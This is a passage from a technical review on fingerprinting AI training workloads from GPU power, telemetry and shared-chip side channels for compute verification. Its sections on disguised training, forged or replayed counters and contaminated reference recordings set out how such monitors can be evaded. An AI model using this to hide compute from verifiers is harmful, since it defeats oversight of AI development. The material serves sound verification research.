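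Kimpson's recordings partly fill the gap left by testing only prompt reading. A classifier trained on Gargiulo and Kulp's ordinary traces flagged all of Kimpson's windows in which undisguised training had the GPU to itself, none of the decode windows and 2.4% of the prompt-reading windows. This is a fairly demanding test of whether the fingerprint carries over, because the model in those recordings had only 168 million parameters, far fewer than any in the original set. But the result depends on the training data. Kimpson also trained a second classifier on 300 new traces recorded to the same design. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.933 on its own held-out traces, but it labelled all of the same, separately recorded prompt-reading windows as training. This may be partly because its alarm threshold came from decode and idle recordings.

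The 97% also depends on the operator cooperating. When Gargiulo and Kulp disguised training as inference, their classifier's detection rate was between 48 and 88% in the hardest test.

None of the traces contains a second job, but Maia and colleagues tested the effect of background work on a GTX 1080, a consumer GPU. They trained a classifier to identify a network's operations from clean signals, then tested it while unrelated work ran in the background. Accuracy fell below 50% once that work took up 45 to 50% of the GPU. This may exaggerate the problem for workload fingerprinting, because identifying single operations takes finer detail than telling training from inference, and because the classifier's training data included no background work.

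The models all fitted on one card, but the largest models have to be split across many. NVIDIA offers bridges that join two or four H200 NVL cards, but Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only one card, so they can't say how their classifier would handle the pauses when cards exchange data. These pauses might make training easier to recognise, or the classifier might misclassify them as idling. Nearby GPUs are less of a problem for a sensor at the cable. Maia and colleagues found no interference in workstations with several GPUs as long as the power cables were more than seven millimetres apart.

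Finally, every trace came from the same card, so the test on unfamiliar models did not test unfamiliar hardware. The older experiment gives some idea of how much changing the hardware matters. When Maia and colleagues trained on one GTX 1080 and tested on another in a different computer, accuracy was 94.5%, close to the result on a single GPU. Accuracy varied more when the type of GPU changed. When they trained on five types of consumer card and tested on a sixth, it ranged from 93.9% for a card closely related to some in the training set down to 61.3% for an older one. Adding signals from that older card to the training data raised its accuracy to 96.5%.

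## Other GPU models and eight-GPU servers

The best evidence that a fingerprint can carry over to new hardware comes from GPU counters. Rahman and Tajdari recorded telemetry on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, in machines with up to eight GPUs. Their classifier separated training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy. A version trained on data from eight of the GPU models worked almost perfectly on the ninth, but versions trained on a single consumer card often did worse than a coin toss on datacenter cards.

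### Nine counters and 1,404 runs

The nine counters are GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, core clock speed, memory clock speed, and the data sent and received over PCIe, the link between a GPU and the rest of its computer. NVIDIA's GPUs have offered all nine since the Pascal generation, and reading them once a second doesn't measurably slow the job. By contrast, Rahman and Tajdari cite a more detailed monitoring system that reads 24 counters through a profiling tool and adds 1,200 to 5,300% to a program's running time.

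The researchers made 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training runs, and the researchers disguised the training in 421 of them. The other training runs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters. Another 352 runs were inference, mostly with language models of up to 671 billion parameters. The remaining 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering and idle GPUs. The paper's text lists 162 distinct workloads, but its breakdown by category adds up to 149. Most runs were short, and the average was under three minutes.

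The software cuts each recording into 30-second windows, starting a new one every 15 seconds, and computes 166 features per window. Of these, 117 are simple statistics such as the mean and the spread, with 13 for each counter. Others describe how regularly a reading repeats, how two counters move together or how memory use grows. A random forest of 400 trees then labels each window as training or not.

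The forest detected 98.9% of training windows and raised false alarms on 3.06% of the others. Its precision was 97.4%, but these rates imply that slightly more than half of the windows contained training.

As with the single-GPU results, how to interpret the accuracy depends heavily on what counted as new. Rahman and Tajdari kept each run entirely in either the training data or the test data, but different runs of the same workload could appear in both. Each workload ran about nine times on average, so the training data usually included other runs of the program being tested. The 98.2% accuracy covers nearly all of the 1,404 runs, including disguised training runs of kinds that were in the training data. On new runs of undisguised work, accuracy was 100%.

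In a harder test, they left out one ordinary workload at a time and trained the classifier on the others. Accuracy on the missing workload averaged 97.6%. That figure is probably the better guide to how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar program.

It's less clear what the classifier has learned. Readings one second apart can only represent rhythms slower than one cycle every two seconds, so they can't capture the rhythm of one-second training steps. Pauses within a step still lower some readings, which widens their spread. Accuracy was 98.15% even with five-second windows, which contain only about five readings, so the classifier can't depend on a clear record of the training rhythm.

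A single measure of how hard the GPU is working isn't enough to distinguish training from other work either. On an H100 NVL, Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training configurations and calculated the arithmetic intensity of each (operations per byte fetched from memory). In 101 of them, it fell within the range for training. Prompt reading at full numerical precision matched training almost exactly. The classifier seems to need combinations of features, since logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, reached just 89.8% on the same task.

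Rahman and Tajdari base their explanation on energy, arguing that training on a given number of tokens takes three times as much energy as inference on them because of the backward pass. This limits how much training a fixed energy budget allows. But it doesn't explain how a classifier can label a 30-second window, because none of the nine counters measures the number of tokens, and a GPU running inference can use as much energy as one running training by processing three times as many.

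### From one GPU model to another

Rahman and Tajdari tested transfer between GPU models in two ways. They first trained a classifier on recordings from one model and tested it on each of the others. Accuracy between datacenter cards was consistently above 90%. Classifiers trained on one of the three consumer cards often scored below 50% on datacenter cards, which is worse than ignoring the counters and always giving the more common of the two labels.

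The classifiers' accuracy on the GPUs they were trained on did not predict this. One trained on the RTX 5080, a desktop gaming card, scored 99.93% on new runs on that card.

In the second test, the researchers trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth:

| GPU model | Memory (GB) | Trained and tested on this model | Trained on the other eight models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RTX 4050 Laptop | 6 | 95.14% | 100% |
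| RTX 5080 | 16 | 99.93% | 100% |
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 97.57% | 100% |
| A100 (40 GB) | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| A100 (80 GB) | 80 | 100% | 100% |
| H100 | 80 | 99.43% | 100% |
| H100 NVL | 94 | 99.52% | 100% |
| H200 | 141 | 99.73% | 100% |
| B200 | 192 | 99.55% | 99.80% |

The paper's text gives 99.4% for the B200, while its table gives 99.80%, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. Surprisingly, for seven of the nine models, the classifier did better when its training data included no recordings from that model. This is probably because the other eight models together provide many more recordings, including other runs of many of the same workloads. For this classifier, variety in the training data seems to matter more than an exact match with the monitored chip.

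The consumer-card classifiers may have failed for several reasons. One is that many features are absolute levels, and a decision tree splits its data at thresholds, such as 4 gigabytes of memory in use. A tree trained on a laptop card with 6 gigabytes can't have learned a memory threshold above that, and a large language model on a B200 exceeds all of them whether it is training or not. The small cards also couldn't run the larger models, so the classifiers' training data didn't include those models.

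The counters also differ between products. A copy of NVIDIA's code in the Chromium repository gives the utilisation counter's sampling period as between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* lists a one-second power average for the Ampere generation and later, except on the A100's chip. These differences are probably not the main problem, because classifiers carried over well between the A100 and newer datacenter cards.

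Repeating the single-card test without absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed could separate these explanations by showing how much of the failure they cause. Rahman and Tajdari also built a two-stage classifier whose second stage distinguishes training from inference without using those levels, and the test could use that stage.

The two tests suggest that a finding from a single cheap device can carry over to other GPUs even when the classifier does not. Telemetry could reveal training on all nine GPU models, but classifiers trained on one consumer card were often useless on datacenter cards. High accuracy on one cheap device is therefore a good reason to repeat the experiment on a datacenter GPU, but weak evidence of how the same classifier would perform there. Maia and colleagues' magnetic sensor had shown a similar pattern.

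Most of the models in the second test had close relatives in the training data, which made the test less demanding. When the researchers left out one A100, the other remained, and when they left out the H200, two H100 models of the same generation remained. The exception was the RTX 4050, the only card of its generation, and the classifier scored 100% on it. That result is encouraging, but a laptop card is a poor substitute for a new datacenter chip. The experiment included no chips from other makers, such as AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

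New workloads may be a bigger problem than new hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp's ordinary classifier rarely mistook Kimpson's prompt-reading windows for training. A second version they published, which was trained on examples of disguised training, mislabelled all of them, even though the windows came from the same type of GPU. Kimpson notes that a verifier could not have told from either classifier which outcome to expect.

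Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was also trained on disguised examples, and they list inference services with many simultaneous users among the workloads they didn't run. The false-alarm rate on a busy production service could therefore be well above 3%, even on a GPU model the classifier was trained on.

Gargiulo and Kulp consider the telemetry results an encouraging sign that their own fingerprints might carry over to other hardware. They may be right, but the telemetry classifier had nine signals, including memory use, while a current probe or a facility meter provides only one.

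### Several GPUs in one server

The largest models that Rahman and Tajdari trained don't fit on one GPU. In 152 runs, they trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters using fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU permanently stores only a slice of the model. Before computing a layer, the GPUs collect the missing slices of its weights from one another (all-gather). After the layer's backward pass, they add up their gradients, and each GPU keeps the part for its own slice (reduce-scatter). Another 72 runs used a simpler method, in which every GPU stores a full copy of the model.

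Rahman and Tajdari report that they detected each multi-GPU training workload at least 99.6% of the time. The 99.6% figure is for one kind of disguised training that they had kept out of the training data, so undisguised multi-GPU training is probably no harder to detect. Their conclusion gives a slightly wider range, 98 to 100%, for unfamiliar workloads on multi-GPU datacenter servers.

The classifier apparently judged each GPU separately. All the runs together lasted about 65 hours by the clock. With a new window every 15 seconds, that is enough for

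65 × 3,600 / 15 = 15,600

windows if each covers a whole server. The paper has 26,496, so it must count a separate window for each GPU. This is good news for a monitor that can read only some of a server's GPUs. It also leaves evidence unused, because eight GPUs whose power rises and falls together are more likely to be working on one job than eight that vary independently. On the other hand, eight windows from the same moment of the same job are probably near-copies, so the test contains fewer independent examples than its size suggests.

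Rahman and Tajdari think multi-GPU training is easier to detect because communication between the GPUs adds evidence. They write that the classifier learned to recognise all-gather and reduce-scatter traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. But none of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic. The two traffic counters cover PCIe, and NVIDIA's manual lists NVLink throughput under separate fields. Elsewhere in the paper, Rahman and Tajdari mention NVLink throughput as an additional signal that a fuller monitoring system could use.

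The classifier could still have detected the communication indirectly. GPUs that wait for data draw less power, and moving slices of a model changes how busy the memory is. On machines without NVLink, the PCIe counters would record the exchange directly. The high detection rate could also have causes unrelated to communication, such as how much memory a large training job fills. The rate was measured, but communication is only a plausible guess at its cause. Recording the NVLink fields alongside the nine counters and training classifiers with and without those fields would show how much the traffic data adds.

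A high detection rate is also only useful if the classifier doesn't mistake multi-GPU inference for training. The recordings allow a relevant comparison because they include inference with models far too large for one card. But the overall false-alarm rate of 3.06% combines that inference with everything from idle GPUs to cryptocurrency mining, so it doesn't show how often the classifier mistakes multi-GPU inference for training.

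In the experiment, unrelated users never shared a server. If each user has whole GPUs, sharing a server should affect telemetry much less than it affects a shared power meter, since most of the counters describe a single GPU. Another user's workload could still affect a GPU's temperature through shared cooling, or slow the data arriving over PCIe. Cloud companies can also divide one GPU between users through virtualisation. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, a 2026 paper by Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, warns that this hides low-level telemetry and makes it hard to attribute work to a particular user.

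Jobs spread over many servers are also untested. GPUs inside one server can exchange data over NVLink, but between servers they have to use a network such as InfiniBand. Rahman and Tajdari expect large-scale training to remain distinctive because it requires so much communication. The longer pauses in large synchronised runs may well make them easier to identify, but tests on a single eight-GPU server can't measure how much.

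Suitable data is scarce partly because of who holds it. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, points out that frontier AI companies have the scale but probably won't publish labelled recordings, while independent researchers can provide labels but lack the scale. It suggests starting with publicly funded clusters. One candidate is Switzerland's Alps cluster, which has more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips and trained the open model Apertus. Telemetry from a similar training run would test the classifier on a far larger job than any in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment.

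### When the operator controls the counters

These results all assume that the readings are genuine. Even with genuine readings, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected only 43 to 87% of unfamiliar disguised training in the hardest of their five rounds.

Whether the readings can be trusted depends on who is being monitored. A cloud customer usually controls only the programs inside a rented machine, so the customer can't easily change counters that the cloud company reads from the hardware or the system underneath. A datacenter's owner controls all of the software and could report made-up readings or replay readings recorded during permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that no improvement to the classifier could detect this, because its input would look exactly like legitimate work.

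Rahman and Tajdari therefore list three protections that their method would need against a datacenter's owner. The first is a way to read the counters that the owner can't alter, for example through a protected part of the GPU's firmware. The second is a hardware-based digital signature on each reading, with a fresh random number, so the owner can't substitute or replay old data. The third is secure start-up for the monitoring software, so nobody can replace the classifier with one that labels everything as inference.

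Today's GPUs fall well short of this. Monfared and colleagues write that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no tamper-evident log. NVIDIA offers a confidential-computing mode that protects a customer's data from the host, but Monfared and colleagues don't consider it a full solution. They cite researchers who broke it at low cost, and note that NVIDIA doesn't promise protection against advanced physical attacks. Kimpson and colleagues say the tamper-resistant reading paths and verified monitoring firmware don't exist yet.

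In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and noted that manufacturers designed the existing performance counters for debugging, without considering that an owner might tamper with them. Ansari says secure on-chip metering of computation is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The review cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, followed by another 4 years before enough chips have the feature.

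In the meantime, an external meter can provide a partial check. Rahman and Tajdari connected their RTX 5080 desktop to a smart plug and compared its readings with the GPU's own. For 13 ordinary workloads, including idling, they found

wall power ≈ 0.97 × GPU reading + 76 watts

The GPU's power reading tracked the real changes closely on average, and the 76 watts came from the rest of the computer. Individual readings differed from the line by about 38 watts (root mean square). A plug like this would expose an owner who reported an idle GPU while it drew several hundred watts, but a false reading within a few tens of watts of the truth would probably pass. The check can't verify memory use or any counter other than power.

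Monfared and colleagues use a different method that needs no trusted counters. They send the GPU a randomly generated computation and time the reply, which takes longer if the GPU is busy with other work. The test uses some of the GPU's time and power. It shows how busy the GPU is, but does not directly show whether the other work is training. They describe the measurements as heuristic signs of use rather than proof.

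Rahman has since turned to external sensors. *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, Rahman's proposal on the research-funding website Manifund, acknowledges that an evader could falsify the telemetry through weaknesses in NVIDIA's software or the operating system. The budget includes a thermal camera, microphones, magnetic sensors, a current probe and six RTX 3090 consumer cards. A classifier trained only on these cards may well fail on datacenter GPUs, as happened with the three consumer cards in the telemetry experiment.

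## Several jobs on one GPU

Most GPU results so far come from GPUs running one job at a time. When two jobs share a GPU, a power sensor records their combined draw, and a classifier trained on single jobs may have no label that fits the mixture. The most relevant measurements are Kimpson's recordings of training and inference sharing an H200. They suggest that a monitor can still detect undeclared work in a mixture if it has good recordings of all the permitted work, although Kimpson didn't test this with unrelated tenants.

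### Three ways to share a GPU

A GPU does its arithmetic in blocks called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and NVIDIA supports three ways for several programs to use them.

With time-slicing, the programs take turns using the whole GPU. Each runs briefly before the driver, the software that controls the GPU, switches to the next. All of them stay in the GPU's memory, so they must fit there together.

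The Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets programs run at the same time. The user can limit each program's share of the SMs, for example to 10% for one and 90% for the other. The programs still share the GPU's cache and memory, so they can slow each other down, as *Flex-MIG* (2025) points out.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the chip into as many as seven partitions, each with its own SMs, cache and memory. A partition's name gives its size. For example, a "2g.20gb" partition of an 80 GB A100 has two of the seven compute slices and 20 GB of memory (*An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds*, 2025). MIG isolates tenants best but is the least flexible. Han, Parekh and colleagues note in *Energy-efficient GPU SM allocation* that it has fewer than 20 fixed configurations and that switching between them takes time and requires restarts.

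The sharing method affects what a sensor records. Under time-slicing, only one program runs at a time, so a fast enough trace is a series of short pieces from different programs. Under MPS and MIG, the programs draw current at the same time, so their signals overlap. A slow meter can't resolve the time slices, so it records a blend in all three cases.

### How often jobs share a GPU

GPU sharing seems to have become less common. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed six months of records from an Alibaba cluster with 155,410 GPUs and found that users rarely share them. About 15% of tasks requested a fraction of a GPU, but those tasks accounted for only 2% of the GPUs requested. In an Alibaba trace from 2020, the figures were 81% and 45%.

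A second analysis of the newer trace, *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026), found similar numbers. In its sample, 11.4% of job records were requests for less than one GPU, and about 78% were requests for exactly one. More than half of the records belong to jobs that never became ready to run, so these figures are a better measure of what users request than of what the GPUs run.

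Li and colleagues say sharing is rare because jobs on the same GPU interfere with each other and because generative models need so much memory that a second job often won't fit. The jobs that do share are almost all small vision and recommendation models running under MPS. The trace also leaves out the pre-training of the largest models, which usually runs on a dedicated cluster. A large training run is therefore unlikely to share its GPUs with unrelated jobs that could interfere with detection.

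Many datacenter GPUs have plenty of spare capacity for a second job. In the Alibaba cluster, the median online inference task used only 6% of its GPU's SM capacity. *MuxFlow* (2023) reports that more than 99% of the GPUs in one company's inference cluster ran below 60% utilisation. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes a cluster where half of the single-GPU jobs averaged under 5% utilisation and over 70% used less than a fifth of the memory. A GPU that officially serves one model may therefore have room for undeclared work, which matters more to a verifier than ordinary sharing between customers.

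### One power reading for every tenant

A GPU with MIG partitions reports utilisation for each partition but power only for the whole GPU. Vamja, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances*, tried to divide that power reading among the tenants so that cloud companies could account for each customer's emissions. Their measurements ruled out the simple rule they had hoped to run inside the GPU's driver.

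Some of a GPU's power draw isn't caused by any tenant's job. An 80 GB A100 draws about 85 watts when idle and 400 to 450 watts at its peak. Vamja and colleagues divide the idle power in proportion to the size of the partitions in use, which is a reasonable accounting convention but not a measurement.

The rest of the power draw is not always additive. When one calculation ran on the GPU's 32-bit arithmetic units and another ran on its 64-bit units at the same time, the GPU drew much less power than the sum of the two separate predictions. The discrepancy was smaller when both calculations used the same type of unit. A tenant's contribution to the total can therefore depend on what another tenant is running.

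They next trained models to estimate each partition's power from its utilisation. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter language model ran in a partition with two compute slices and a 7-billion-parameter model ran in one with three. The sum of the two estimates missed the measured total by about 40% on average. To fix the total, they rescaled the estimates:

P_k = (E_k / ΣE) × P_active

E_k is the estimated active power of partition k, ΣE is the sum of the estimates for all partitions, and P_active is the measured power above idle. The rescaled values always add up to the measured total, but the split between partitions could still be wrong, and no sensor measures a single partition's power to check it directly. The best available check is whether one tenant's share stays steady when its neighbour's load changes. The share stayed steadier when Vamja and colleagues trained the model on separate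 readings from each partition while the jobs were running.

This may be good enough for an emissions report but is a poor basis for fingerprinting. At any moment, the formula multiplies every tenant's estimate by the same factor. If the model doesn't predict a dip in one tenant's power, the formula spreads the dip over all the tenants, so part of a training job's rhythm could show up in the wrong partition. The method also needs the GPU's utilisation counters, which an external probe doesn't provide. An observer who trusts those counters would probably do better to classify workloads directly from them.

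Predicting the total power of known jobs is easier than working out each job's share from the total. Han and colleagues ran 121 pairs of workloads side by side on a V100, an older datacenter GPU, using MPS. The workloads included training, inference and scientific code. Their models predicted each pair's combined power with an error of 5 to 10%, using measurements of each workload running alone. A verifier who knew which jobs should be running could compare such a prediction with the measured power. But on a GPU drawing 600 watts, the same percentage error would be 30 to 60 watts, enough to hide a small extra job.

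### Checking for undeclared work

Kimpson's method only checks whether a recording resembles the work the operator declared, so it does not need to split or predict total power.

Kimpson recorded a total of 23.4 hours of the H200's supply current, in 62 runs on different days. The declared work was a small language model reading prompts, the same model generating text, and an idle GPU. In other runs the GPU only trained, alternated between training and inference, or kept both in memory as two processes that the driver time-sliced. Three runs were time-sliced, with training meant to get 25, 50 or 75% of the GPU's time. The remaining runs contained non-AI work or training disguised in other ways.

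The detector is an isolation forest. It builds 500 trees, each of which splits the windows of declared work again and again at random values of randomly chosen features. An unusual window ends up alone after only a few splits, while a typical one takes many more. The standard score is

s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the window and c is the number expected for ordinary data of the same size. A typical window scores about 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as the window becomes easier to isolate. Kimpson trained the forest on 680 five-second windows and set the threshold on 340 others, half of them text generation and half idling. The threshold came out at 0.629, so the detector flags a window if it takes less than about two thirds of the expected number of splits.

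The detector flagged every window of side-by-side training and at least 99.9% of the windows in each of the other groups of disguised training. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of the text-generation windows and 0.1% of the idle ones.

Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor on that day's recordings, which contained 192 training episodes embedded in declared inference. The episodes lasted from 5.1 seconds to four minutes. Four were cut off when a recording ended, and the monitor detected the other 188. For episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. That is about as fast as the alarm rule allows, since a new window starts every second and an alarm requires three flagged windows. Another 47 episodes began while an alarm was already on, and Kimpson counted them as detected after checking that the monitor was mostly quiet between episodes.

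The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This sounds better than it is, because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for only 0.475. The monitor raised no alarm during text generation, but so short a test can't establish a low rate. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of F per hour, the chance of seeing none in 0.475 hours is e^(−0.475F). This drops to 5% at

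F = −ln(0.05) / 0.475 ≈ 6.3

so the result is still compatible with about six false alarms an hour. The test day included no prompt reading at all, so the false-alarm rate on that work is unknown.

All the embedded episodes alternated with inference, so the evidence on side-by-side training comes from the three earlier runs, which total about 43 minutes. The margin in those runs was thin. In the run with an even split, the lowest window score was 0.658. When Kimpson resampled the recordings used to set the threshold, the threshold varied between 0.545 and 0.641, so the lowest score was only 0.017 above the top of that range.

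### Why mixing matters less for this check

A conventional classifier assigns each window to one of its known classes. If it has learned only from single jobs, a mixture of two may look like either of them, or like a third job that isn't running. Kimpson applied a classifier trained on Gargiulo and Kulp's ordinary recordings to the side-by-side runs. It flagged every window when training was meant to get 25% or 75% of the GPU's time, but none when the split was even, so detection did not simply get easier as training's share grew.

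Teaching a classifier about mixtures would take a lot of recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp's dataset contains 93 ordinary workloads, which can form

93 × 92 / 2 = 4,278

pairs, even before anyone varies how much of the GPU each job gets. A check for undeclared work avoids this problem. It doesn't have to recognise the second job, only to notice that the mixture no longer looks like the declared work alone. It should fail mainly when the second job changes the signal very little, so small jobs are the hard case. Kimpson didn't test side-by-side runs with a training share below 25%.

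Kimpson also trained a conventional classifier on recordings of declared work and training from this GPU, without any side-by-side examples. It flagged every side-by-side window too, along with 1.5% of the text-generation windows. Much of the detector's success may therefore come from having recordings of the declared work on the same GPU.

But that classifier gave almost all the declared windows used to set its threshold a score of exactly zero, so the threshold was also zero. Once its first stage had identified a window as AI work, a single vote for training from the 500 trees in its second stage was enough to flag the window. The classifier was therefore in effect checking for anything unlike the declared work, which supports Kimpson's choice of question.

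The drawback is a less informative alarm, which shows only that the GPU ran something undeclared, not whether it was training. Undeclared non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time, whereas the conventional classifier raised no alarm. A higher score does not make training more likely, because training and non-AI work scored in the same range. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation.

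Permitted jobs can also mix with each other, which could be a serious problem in a cloud. If customers may run any two of 20 declared jobs together, there are 190 possible pairs, and the detector could classify each pair as undeclared until the verifier has recorded it. The check therefore suits a GPU with a short, fixed list of permitted jobs much better than one whose partitions anyone can rent.

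### When the reference recordings are wrong

The detector depends entirely on its reference, the recordings from which it learns declared work and sets its threshold. Kimpson changed the reference on purpose to see how the check fails:

| Reference | Side-by-side training windows flagged | Embedded training episodes | Effect on declared work |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | All 188 detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
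| Text generation only | 100% | 164 of 188 began with an alarm already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Learned from text generation only, but idling also used to set the threshold | 0% | All 188 missed | No alarms |

If the reference contains only text generation, the monitor raises an alarm on an idle GPU almost all the time, because the reference has no examples of one. The verifier soon realises that the reference is incomplete.

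The last case is more dangerous because a verifier would see no alarms and no sign that the monitor had failed. The threshold is set so that only 5% of the calibration windows score above it. A detector trained only on text generation gives idle windows very high scores, so including them raised the threshold to 0.786. Hidden training then scored below the threshold, as did all the declared work.

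The monitor can also miss training if its reference data includes training. Kimpson added 18 windows of ordinary training to the 340 used to set the threshold, so that training made up about 5% of the new total. The detector then missed the whole side-by-side run with an even split. Similarly, when training made up 7% of the recordings the detector learns from, it missed every window of a previously unseen full fine-tuning run.

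One safeguard is to run a known training job from time to time and check that the monitor raises an alarm. An ordinary training job would have exposed the monitor in the table that flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows, but not the contaminated threshold, because the detector still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. The test job therefore has to resemble declared work as closely as a hidden job would.

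Kimpson also recommends that verifiers witness the reference recordings, spread them over several sessions and test the monitor on declared work that it hasn't learned from. Witnessing may be the hardest part, since the verifier has to rule out training without yet having a working detector for it. Kimpson likens this to verifying nuclear warheads against a template, where the inspectors first need evidence that the template is a real warhead.

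### One small model and no other tenants

All the AI work in Kimpson's recordings used one model with 168 million parameters on one GPU. The declared inference and the hidden training therefore shared an architecture, and one operator controlled both. A real service might run many models under changing load, and Kimpson didn't measure how the size of the reference or the number of false alarms would grow with that variety.

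The two processes also took turns on the GPU under the driver's time-slicing. The recordings include no jobs running simultaneously under MPS or in separate MIG partitions, where their currents would overlap. Overlap might make a small second job harder to detect, or it might change the signal enough to make detection easier. A test with two unrelated customers in separate partitions would show whether the method works in an ordinary cloud.

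The recorder had no filter to remove frequencies above its range, so some high-frequency noise may have appeared as lower frequencies. Kimpson estimates that this could add at most 0.32% to the signal's variance during training. When the GPU was idle, however, the real signal was weak, and this noise could be up to 13 times as large as the rest. Idle recordings helped set the detector's threshold, so it might need a different one with another recorder.

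### Fingerprinting from inside a shared chip

A program can sometimes identify another program on the same chip without a power sensor, because the two compete for shared resources. Researchers demonstrated this on cloud FPGAs before it became a concern for partitioned datacenter GPUs. Fang, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *Gotcha! I Know What You are Doing on the FPGA Cloud*, placed a measuring circuit beside one of eight other circuits on an Intel Arria 10 FPGA. They measured the speed of the measuring circuit's own traffic over PCIe, which both circuits used.

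A random forest identified the neighbouring circuit with 88% accuracy. Accuracy was about 80% in another test, where the model only had to recognise one target circuit but half of the traces came from circuits absent from its training data. Commercial clouds didn't yet let several customers share an FPGA, so Fang and colleagues ran both circuits themselves on Intel's research cloud.

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) tested MIG partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a datacenter GPU in one module. The observing program ran in one partition with ordinary user rights, and the program to be identified ran in another. MIG gives each partition its own SMs and memory, but on the GH200 the partitions share a driver and some of the hardware that manages memory. Activity in one partition can therefore cause small delays in another, and the researchers used those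 delays as their trace.

One method identified 25 GPU applications with nearly 94% accuracy, using 100 recorded traces of each. It also identified 20 language models with up to 94% accuracy, where guessing would give 5%. The same method identified 25 CPU benchmarks with up to 89% accuracy, so the shared driver leaked information even about programs that didn't use the GPU.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues also tested whether the language models' fingerprints carried over to another cloud. They trained a classifier on a GH200 at CloudLab, a research cloud, and tested it on a GH200 with a different driver version at Lambda, a commercial provider. Accuracy was 72%, far above chance, but reaching it required some data from the second machine because they standardised the features separately for each one. Changing providers can therefore reduce accuracy a lot even when the chip is the same.

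It's harder to say how well this would work for monitoring long jobs. The cross-provider classifier relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, which a training job might not repeat for days. The GPU tests used sample applications and language model inference, with no training and only one neighbour at a time. An AI verifier would also have to run the observing program through a driver that the operator controls.

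NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider the leak a security issue, partly because the information is coarse and partly because untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. The researchers disagree with the second reason because their method doesn't require shared NVLink. Coarse information may be enough for workload fingerprinting, since even the running model's name is more than most power classifiers try to determine.

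## One training run across thousands of GPUs

When several jobs share a GPU, unrelated work mixes into each job's signal. But in a large training run, the power of thousands of GPUs rises and falls in much the same pattern at the same time, which can make the run easier to recognise than training on a single GPU. How much easier depends on how the software divides the work and how far the GPUs' power drops when they pause together.

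### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. This arrangement causes the shared drop in power at each gradient exchange. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, explains that power drops because the arithmetic ends, not because communication starts. Developers therefore try to overlap communication with arithmetic, but most of these jobs still have a substantial wait at the end of each step.

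Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer, so several GPUs compute parts of the same multiplication. The GPUs exchange partial results several times per layer, which can mean hundreds of very brief waits in one training step. A facility meter is too slow to resolve these waits, so they mostly appear as slightly lower average power during the compute phase.

Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs, like stations on an assembly line. The software cuts the batch into m small batches and sends them through p stages. Later stages have nothing to do until the first small batch arrives, and stages run out of work again as the last one passes through. In the simplest schedule, with equally fast stages, each GPU is idle for this share of the time:

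(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 8 pipeline stages and 32 small batches, the idle share is 7/39, or about 18%. The stages idle at different times, so the pipeline's total power rises and falls gradually. But a large run has many copies of the pipeline working in step, so the gaps still repeat every iteration.

Expert parallelism is used for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks (experts), and places the experts on different GPUs. A router sends each token to a few experts, so tokens have to travel between GPUs and back. A GPU with a popular expert works longer while the others wait. These waits are short and vary with the data, so they mostly add irregular fluctuations rather than another regular rhythm.

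Large runs usually combine several of these methods. The cluster-level cadence comes mainly from the data-parallel exchange, because all the GPUs in the run wait for it at the same time.

### Slow GPUs and checkpoints

If a power limit slows one GPU in a synchronous training run, the other GPUs have to wait for it, and their power draw falls too. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at a 150-megawatt Meta datacenter with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. When a power device nears its limit, Meta therefore slows all the GPUs it supplies slightly instead of slowing a few of them a lot.

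A slow GPU lowers the cadence but doesn't eliminate it. If a one-second step starts taking 1.2 seconds, the cadence drops from 1 to 0.83 cycles a second on every GPU in the run. Kimpson and colleagues cite production studies in which overheating, congested networks and similar faults cut a job's speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature alone shifted the speed of one large run by 1 to 2% over a day. A detector that looks for a single fixed frequency could miss a run whose cadence drifts this much.

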